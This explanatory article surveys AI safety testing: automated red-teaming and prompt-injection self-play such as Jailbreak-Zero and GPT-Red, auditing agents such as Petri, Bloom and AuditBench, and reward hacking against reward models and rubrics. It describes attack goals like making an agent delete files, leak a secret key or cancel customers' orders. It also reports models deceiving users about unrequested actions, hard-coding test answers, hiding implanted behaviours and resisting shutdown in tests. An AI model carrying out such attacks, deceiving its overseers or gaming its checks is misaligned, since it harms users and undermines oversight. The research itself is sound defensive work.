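*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, argues against testing models on fixed lists of harmful requests. Such a list can't cover every risk, and developers can train a model to refuse the listed requests without making it safer in general. The project instead searches for any violation of a written policy, using 14 policies from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on subjects such as privacy, elections and violent crime. Each policy is a much looser goal than a single request, and there are far fewer policies than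 listed requests.

The red-team model, Gemma 3 27B, reads a policy and writes thousands of prompts, without any strategies from human experts. The model under test, usually Llama 3.1 8B, answers each prompt five times. A prompt counts as successful only if Llama Guard finds all five answers unsafe, so the goal is loose but the scoring is strict. Hu and colleagues then measure three things besides the success rate:

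coverage = share of policies on which more than 10% of prompts succeed, not counting near-duplicates

diversity = average number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy

fidelity = average of (perplexity of real users' prompts ÷ perplexity of the attack prompts)

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, here a small one fine-tuned on real users' prompts. A fidelity of 1 would mean the attacks were no more unusual than real prompts.

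Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the red-team model to favor successful prompts over unsuccessful ones. They could also remove near-duplicates from the successful examples, or add pairs that ranked the more natural of two successful prompts higher.

| Version of the red-team model | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9 | 21% | 196 | 0.475 |
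| No fine-tuning, but steered towards new topics and natural wording | 7 | 15% | 216 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned on successful prompts | 13 | 56% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Fine-tuned, fewer near-duplicates | 12 | 53% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Fine-tuned, natural wording preferred | 12 | 51% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Fine-tuned, both changes | 12 | 48% | 321 | 0.506 |

Fine-tuning for success alone made the prompts less varied and less natural, as happened to a greater degree with Perez and colleagues' questions. Removing near-duplicates almost doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points. The last version does better than the original on every measure, but it succeeds less often than the version trained only for success. The policies are the same in every row, so the looseness of the goals does not explain these large differences in variety.

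To test generalization, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned only on the nine policies that the original model already covered. Success rose two- to fourfold on those nine and on new policies, for which the red-team model had seen no successful examples. Success then exceeded 10% on four of the five remaining policies. With more than 3,000 examples per training policy, success on new policies began to fall.

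This is a better result on unseen goals than NVIDIA's, but the test was easier in some ways. All 14 policies come from one classification of harms, and the same judge scored the training and the test. NVIDIA's red-team model had to switch from insults to computer code, and a different kind of judge scored the code.

The project's best-known results come from the older kind of test, which used 200 fixed requests from HarmBench. The red-team model, without fine-tuning, succeeded on 99.5% of them against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had 30 tries at each request, using prompts selected from 1,000 by testing them on smaller models. If all requests were equally hard and the tries were independent, a 16% success rate per prompt would be enough to reach 99.5%.

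Hu and colleagues also trained the model under test to refuse the prompts they had found. After two rounds, the fine-tuned red-team model's success rate had fallen only from 48% to 39%, because they retrained it after each round too. OpenAI now runs this kind of contest continuously.

### GPT-Red: a new goal and a changing opponent

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-team model that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. Training started from GPT-5.5 and took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI keeps the model for internal use.

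The attacker and several defender models train at the same time through self-play. Each episode begins with an ordinary task for a defender, such as researching a question on the web, and one place where an outsider could insert text, such as a single search result. The attacker receives a specific goal, such as making the defender delete a directory or send a secret key to an outside address. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves the goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the task.

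Programs and judge models check that each attack is valid before giving any reward. An outsider might control the text of a web page but not the search tool, so an attack that alters the tool earns nothing. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for something like a translation. Li and colleagues' investigators had no such check and often succeeded by getting a model to repeat a threat from the prompt.

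The checks don't remove every loophole. In one exercise, a defender had instructions never to output certain symbols, and the attacker wrote in Chinese and asked for a reply in Chinese. The reply broke the rule as the grading program applied it, though hardly in a way that matters. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases.

Some goals in GPT-Red's training are loose. In some tasks, the attacker succeeds if the defender breaks any one of several instructions, and jailbreaks get a higher reward the closer the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. But every episode has a stated goal, which the attacker can't replace with an easier kind of harm.

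Stated goals were not enough to keep the attacks varied. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Attackers that trained alone, against defenders that did not learn, were more prone to mode collapse and worked less well on models other than the defender they had trained against. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for either finding. They recommend training against many defenders with different strengths, so that the attacker has to look for each one's weaknesses.

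In a demonstration with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight. Wallace and colleagues consider this a good sign, although it counts as poor transfer by the usual measure. An attacker generalizes if it can find a working attack for each new model, even if no single attack works on many models. An attacker that is good at finding each model's quirks may well produce attacks that transfer badly.

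GPT-Red itself did generalize to new situations. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition and replaced the human-written attacks with ones GPT-Red wrote against GPT-5.1. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human testers in 13%. GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts on the defender. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from practising on its target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

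GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes messages from customers. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

### How GPT-5.6 fared on held-out attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on some of GPT-Red's attacks and kept others for testing. For one collection of attacks, it trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. Wallace and colleagues also held out a dataset from each area of use, and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with many tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the held-out attacks, depending on the test set.

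GPT-5.6 did better on some other tests. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the competition's original human attacks, apart from one that the grader had misjudged. But the human attacks were a fixed, older set, and people who could adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6 might succeed more often.

The largest reported gain was on a type of attack that GPT-Red had discovered, in which the inserted text imitates the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 96%. The two models differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so the gain isn't a clean measure of GPT-Red's effect. In a smaller but more informative experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: an ordinary model with instructions to attack, the same model with the ability to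 test drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker were the most robust on held-out tests.

### Looseness, number of goals and variety of opponents

A long list of precise goals can cover the same failures as one vague goal and still train a red-team model very differently. Suppose there are 1,000 non-overlapping goals of 15 bits each. If achieving any of them counts as success, the combined objective is only about 5 bits, roughly the same as Perez and colleagues' offensiveness score. If each episode instead has one assigned goal, the attacker's objective is always 15 bits. A trick that achieves only one of the 1,000 goals earns the full reward in the first case, but a thousandth of it on average in the second.

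This gives assigned goals an advantage in breadth, but an attacker can still use one tactic for all of them. Beutel and colleagues found attacks for unrelated goals that all used a request for a satirical article. GPT-Red's predecessors converged on a few strategies against a single defender, even though they had a specific goal each time. A search seems to find a wider range of harms when it assigns many goals, and a wider range of tactics when the attacker faces different opponents.

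| System | Looseness of each goal | Goals in training | Opponents in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Loose | 1 | 1 |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Fairly loose, with specific examples | 15 | 1 per version |
| Jailbreak-Zero | Loose | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-Red | Mostly specific | Many, across many tasks | Many, some of them learning |

The three systems of 2026 all trained on more than one goal and had some success on new goals or in new scenarios, but their goals varied widely in how specific they were. Jailbreak-Zero generalized to related harms without needing precise goals, while GPT-Red was still able to generalize to new settings when its goals were precise. This suggests that training on a range of goals helps generalization more than keeping the goals vague, but the systems also differ in their models, data, judges and computing power.

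None of these experiments varied only how loose the objective was. That would require two red-team models with the same opponents and the same set of failures to find, one rewarded for finding any failure in the set and the other only for finding the failure it was assigned. Beutel and colleagues came closest, but they added a reward for similarity to an example and kept the moderation score in both versions.

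The effect of the number of goals is just as uncertain. NVIDIA's pilot had fewer goals but also a different reward, and Hu and colleagues varied the number of examples per policy, not the number of policies. Wallace and colleagues describe what happened when GPT-Red had fewer opponents, but they don't report a version of it with one broad goal, or a GPT-5.6 trained without its attacks. There is therefore better evidence for training defenders against an attacker that keeps learning than for giving that attacker precise goals.

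## Auditing agents that are not told what to look for

Every red-team model described so far pursued either a harm score or a list of goals. Developers can only list failures they have thought of, and deployed models also fail in ways nobody has identified. Anthropic's *Petri* argues for a wider search because each hand-built test needs its own simulated environment, test cases and scoring. A developer can therefore build only a few such tests, and will probably miss much of what matters.

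An auditing agent is a language model that uses tools to investigate another model for unwanted behaviour. With such an agent, testing takes much less effort. The agent can try hundreds of situations and report anything worrying, so its acceptance set can be far larger than a list of goals.

Generalized adversarial testing tackles the same problem by letting the tester not only write inputs but also alter the model's internal activations or fine-tune its weights, which most users can't do. The reasoning comes from engineering, where a bridge has to hold several times its expected load. If a model behaves well even under this kind of tampering, its failures on ordinary inputs should be very rare. But a model that fails under tampering may still rarely fail on ordinary inputs, because altering activations may cause some failures that no input could.

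### Petri: from a scenario to 38 scores

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. It has since used the tool to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and in 2026 Anthropic handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, which documents the third version, an audit works as follows:

1. A researcher picks or writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. Petri comes with over 170, including one about flattering a user who is having a manic episode.
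2. The auditor, a language model, invents the user and writes a system prompt for the model under test.
3. The auditor talks to the model for up to 30 turns. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the model calls.
4. If the model resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try something else.
5. A judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy or concerning behaviour, and cites the messages behind each score.

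Researchers then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Petri's auditor gets fairly specific instructions, since a seed describes a situation and often hints at the behaviour of interest. The scoring is much looser, because a conversation aimed at one problem can score highly for another.

The first version of Petri tested 14 models with 111 seeds and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse, among other behaviours. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds and three judges scored every conversation, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. In the transcripts, it repeatedly took actions that nobody had requested, then misrepresented them when the user asked. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their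 absolute level depends on how many seeds could elicit each behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

There is little published evidence on how well Petri's judge agrees with people. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* (2026) compared the judge with human ratings on one dimension, whether the model showed awareness of being tested, and then changed the judge to score that dimension by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human ratings, but the paper's summary gives no figure for the agreement.

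### Bloom: a test for one stated behaviour

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is for researchers who already know which behaviour they want to measure. It has four stages. A model studies the description of the behaviour and any examples, then writes scenarios that might elicit it. An auditor acts out each scenario until the behaviour appears or the turns run out. Finally, a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the behaviour was present. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

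Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out long-term sabotage when instructed to, self-preservation, and favouring themselves when acting as judges. They ran three sets of 100 conversations per model for each behaviour. The resulting rate is an average over scenarios that Bloom generated to produce the behaviour, whereas the propensity bound estimates how often a given prompt produces it.

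To check that the tests measured the right thing, the team used system prompts to give models ten unusual behaviours, and compared each model with an unmodified copy. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. The team read the transcripts and found that the unmodified model promoted itself about as much.

They also labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours. The best of 11 judges, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. The team had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes these two models made, which probably raised both correlations. The correlation could also differ in the current version, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, which has over 20 built-in behaviours and runs the scenarios with Petri's auditor. By default, that auditor gets 15 turns and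 can't roll a conversation back.

Even a test for one behaviour can cover too little of it. Microsoft measured how much of a behaviour was covered by tests from ASSERT, a similar tool. Across five behaviours, including sycophancy and unsafe health advice, ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much as those from a simpler in-house method.

### Anthropic's three agents of 2025

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that came before Petri and Bloom. Anthropic tested all three on models in which researchers had implanted behaviours, so the right answers were known.

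| Agent | What it was told | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation agent | Which behaviour to test for | 88% of its tests told models with and without the behaviour apart |
| Red-teaming agent | To look for anything concerning | Found 7 of 10 behaviours |
| Investigator | To work out a model's hidden goal | Succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when many runs were combined |

The agent with the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, but the rates measure different things, and building a test for a known behaviour is easier than discovering an unknown one. The red-teaming agent found its seven behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel, and a person had to sort through many possibly concerning transcripts to confirm them. When Anthropic ran this agent on Claude 4, one of the behaviours it found was a "spiritual bliss" state, a drift towards spiritual language in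 long conversations, which few testers would have thought to look for.

The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which partly show what happens inside the network. It often stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many copies and pooling their findings helped because the copies started with different hypotheses. Three of four human teams had solved the same challenge earlier. Anthropic had also used this challenge while developing the investigator, so even 42% may be higher than the investigator would manage on a new one.

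### AuditBench: 56 models with implanted behaviours

One hidden goal and ten behaviours are too few to show which tools help an auditing agent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

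They implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 fictional documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on answers with the confessions edited out. The other, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write.

The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, doesn't know which behaviour to look for. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools, running the agent with each set 16 times on each of 56 models, so each set's overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

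All the agents could chat with the model and set its system prompt. Some could also write the start of the model's answer (prefilling), have the model write the user's message instead of its own (user sampling), or have it continue a text outside the chat format (text completion). In the "scaffolded" versions of these three tools, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, and the agent received all the results.

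Five tools used the model's internals. Two were steering vectors, which push the activations towards honesty in one case and confession in the other. Sparse autoencoders split the activations into labelled features, activation oracles describe them in words, and the logit lens shows which words the model would be likely to predict from an intermediate layer. The last tool gave the agent summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations from an automated Petri audit of the same model.

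| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion didn't help on their own, but all three helped a great deal when a second model supplied many different inputs. The gain seems to come mostly from the number and variety of the inputs.

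Success also depends heavily on how the behaviours were implanted. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 87% and 83% of runs with the two groups of document-trained models. Given the overall rate of 58%, it must have succeeded on only about 31% of runs with the conversation-trained ones. A model that learned a behaviour from documents may well reveal it when asked to continue a document. Conversation-trained models with KTO were the hardest to audit. Nine of the 12 added tools lowered the success rate on those models, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

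Tools that access a model's internals didn't always improve the audit. On document-trained models with supervised training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%, but on KTO-trained models they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. AuditBench measures whether an agent can identify a behaviour, not whether tampering can trigger it, so it doesn't directly evaluate generalized adversarial testing.

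### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Several tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to turn into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often don't use the tools they have. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. With prefilling, agents often had the model start with words it would probably have written anyway, which reveals little.

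Some tools also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without summaries almost never raised.

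The remaining difficulty is forming the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew peppier over the course of a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents misread it as sycophancy.

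When an agent did follow up a clue, it could succeed far more often. Without extra tools, it identified one model's bias against AI regulation in one run out of 16. Features about AI governance from the sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, and scaffolded prefilling raised it to 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, user sampling produced messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages revealed the secret, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

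### Coverage and false alarms

In AuditBench, loose audits with Petri mostly found different things from tighter audits, rather than more things. Agents with Petri summaries identified the models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that had only chat. But they identified the models with strong views on animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents. Most of Petri's default seeds at the time involved high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with animal welfare. An audit with a very loose judge can still be narrow if its scenarios cover a narrow range of situations.

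The best example of an unnamed failure in AuditBench was unintentional. Sheshadri and colleagues had a model read 11,060 transcripts from audits of their first set of models and flag any behaviour that they had not implanted. In 20% of the transcripts, the model under test finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. Almost all of these came from KTO-trained models, and the cause was a mistake in the training data. After the team fixed the data and retrained, the rate in the worst model fell from 66% of answers to under 1%. Nobody had designed a test for this behaviour, so a list of known failures would have missed it.

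The same scan flagged other odd behaviours, but the team could not reliably reproduce any of them in about 17,000 further answers. False alarms are hard to avoid with a loose objective. If each of Petri's 38 scores were wrongly high in 1% of conversations, and the errors were independent, 32% of conversations (1 − 0.99³⁸) would contain at least one false alarm, compared with 1% for a test of a single behaviour. AuditBench's success rate does not reflect false alarms, because the agent makes ten guesses and is not penalized for wrong ones.

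### Dependence on scenarios, auditors and implanted behaviours

Results also depend on which model runs the audit. When Gupta and colleagues gave the same Bloom scenarios to different auditors, GPT-5 barely brought out the increasingly peppy behaviour. The model with the behaviour scored about 1 point higher than its unmodified copy when GPT-5 was the auditor, and about 6 points higher with the other auditors. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor is poor at eliciting a behaviour.

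Invented scenarios may also be unlike real use. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes a method in which the auditor revises each message after feedback from the model under test. The accompanying paper, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), measures how often a model mistakes an audit for the real conversation when it sees one of each. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method raised this rate from 10% to 26%, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Spending similar computation on more attempts at each scenario produced more concerning behaviour but less realistic conversations. Some of the real misbehaviour that a wider search finds may therefore occur only in contrived situations.

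When Anthropic made the scenarios in *Petri 2.0* more realistic by placing opportunities for misbehaviour later and among routine material, some models overlooked those opportunities, which lowered their scores for acting without permission. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids inventing much of the scenario by starting from transcripts of real coding sessions. It also points to Gram, a 2026 tool whose auditor is told to observe the model instead of attacking it. Models that suspect a test may behave differently than they would otherwise, which weakens any conclusion from an audit about their behaviour in real use.

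Implanting behaviours lets researchers calculate a success rate, but implanted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, while behaviours that emerge during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Success rates differed widely between their four training methods, which shows how much the way a model acquires a behaviour could matter. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

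### Are the failures more general?

None of these experiments ran a loose audit and a tight one on the same models and then measured how well the failures they found transferred. The closest evidence comes from follow-up work on individual findings. During the first Petri audits, Anthropic noticed that several models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organizations they worked for. It then tested seven models, removing one feature of the scenario at a time. Across models from different developers, reporting fell most when the instructions no longer gave the model freedom to act on its own. Some models even reported an organization for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may be following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

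So the open-ended search found a behaviour that many models share, but a narrower experiment was needed to show that they share it and to identify the conditions behind it. Bloom can similarly test whether a behaviour recurs on new inputs. Gupta and colleagues repeated each of 50 scenarios five times, then made five slightly different versions of each of ten scenarios. Some scenarios elicited the behaviour nearly every time and others almost never, even when details changed. In the rest, a small difference in the conversation could change the outcome. A single striking transcript from a loose audit doesn't show how reliably its scenario elicits the behaviour, so developers need to repeat and vary the scenario before treating the failure as general. They need the same check when they use audits as held-out tests of safety training, because a failure that disappears from one scenario may still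 occur in another.

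## Reward models: one overall score or a list of criteria

The searches described so far look for inputs that make a fixed model fail. Training is also a search, but it changes the model until its answers score well. For open-ended tasks, the score often comes from a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which answers they prefer. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training tends to find it.

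### How training finds a reward model's errors

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better, or have another model choose by applying general or specific principles. The reward model R learns to score the preferred answer y₁ above the rejected answer y₂. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the usual loss for one pair:

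loss = −log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that people prefer y₁. The predicted probability is 73% if y₁ scores one point higher and 95% if it scores three points higher.

Developers then train another model, called the policy, to maximize its average score minus a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. Red-team models have the same objective, with a harm score in place of R. The comparisons cover a tiny share of possible answers, so R has to extrapolate to the rest. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether or not those scores are accurate.

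A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows the result. Suppose a model gives one of three answers:

- A, 49% of the time, with a true quality of 0.9
- B, 49% of the time, with a true quality of 0.6
- C, 2% of the time, with a true quality of 0.4

The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 if the answer has an irrelevant feature, which only C has. A then scores 0.54, B 0.36 and C 0.64. This reward model looks good in an ordinary test, since it ranks 92% of random pairs of different answers correctly. Suppose we then use best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

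| Answers drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With four draws, selection usually picks A over B, which is correct. With 100 draws, C appears at least once 87% of the time and is selected whenever it appears. The score keeps rising while true quality falls well below its starting point. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's accuracy among the best answers matters more than its overall accuracy.

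*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so this error does no harm when answers are selected by score.

### The over-optimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far one can safely optimize against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the answers with the gold model.

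They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors pull the score down later. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 10 bits of selection), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 16 bits).

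Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed reliable under more optimization. A larger policy gained less from optimization but over-optimized by about the same amount. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

One of the sample questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Of 100 answers, the highest was about a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't measure the harm caused when its ratings differ from people's.

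### What later work changed

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preferences. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model slows the decline, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each further round helps less.

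Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation s, they prove for a simplified model that

gain in true quality ≤ s √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimization can't add anything and may do harm. More data raises the limit very slowly. If every answer were relevant (p = 1), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by less than 40%.

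They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost as well, so it is less certain that growth follows the square root than that it is slow.

### Replacing one score with a checklist

A single score comes without reasons, which makes its errors hard to notice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models can also take on value biases from the language models they are built on.

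The alternative is to write down what a good answer needs. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each training prompt its own checklist of 7 to 20 criteria, which a language model wrote with a reference answer in view. A judge checks each criterion, and the reward is

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a stated pitfall. In another version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives a single mark from 1 to 10.

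Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best version trained with a checklist scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a version trained on a judge's overall mark without one. It scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria specific to each prompt.

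A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. All the checklist rows below use the version with a single mark.

| What the judge had when scoring | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
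| A checklist written by people | 34.8% |

The checklist and the reference answer each added about 8 percentage points, and together they added 12. Much of the benefit credited to explicit criteria therefore comes from giving the judge the right answer. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers in training and on HealthBench, so the policy could have raised its score by learning to exploit that judge's weaknesses. The GPQA result is better evidence of real improvement because GPQA questions have fixed answers.

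Adding up criteria also lets an answer that misses a critical criterion recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, meeting one important criterion and one optional criterion makes up for missing an essential one. The weighted sum therefore accepts many combinations that no expert would, even though the checklist may look tight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also considers requiring a group of criteria to be met together, which closes this loophole for the criteria in that group.

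### Precise criteria that miss what matters

One of Gunjal and colleagues' example questions is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. The reference answer is a single sentence that correctly states it dissolves better in ethanol. By the formula above, this sentence would earn only 36% of the reward, for reaching the right conclusion and avoiding one pitfall. The other criteria require explanations and examples. Most are reasonable, since the question calls for reasoning, but one simply rewards additional detail. No criterion penalizes padding, and the only false claim penalized is the one named as a pitfall.

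In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a policy behaves when it is trained against such lists. They separated cases where the judge gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet from cases where the judge applies the list correctly but the list is incomplete. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results.

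The study tracked the judge's errors by checking, every 25 steps, the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. With the weak judge, the share of this credit that all three stronger models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical errors were giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and inferring a claim that the answer never made. Both judges made the same kinds of errors in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

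A better judge did not make up for the incomplete checklists. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they had the checklist, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

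Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the lists contain. In their sample, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% rewarded correctness or the absence of a fault. Developers can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might be wrong or tedious. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and a dislike of long answers could explain part of the judges' preference, but it is less likely to explain the drop in factual correctness.

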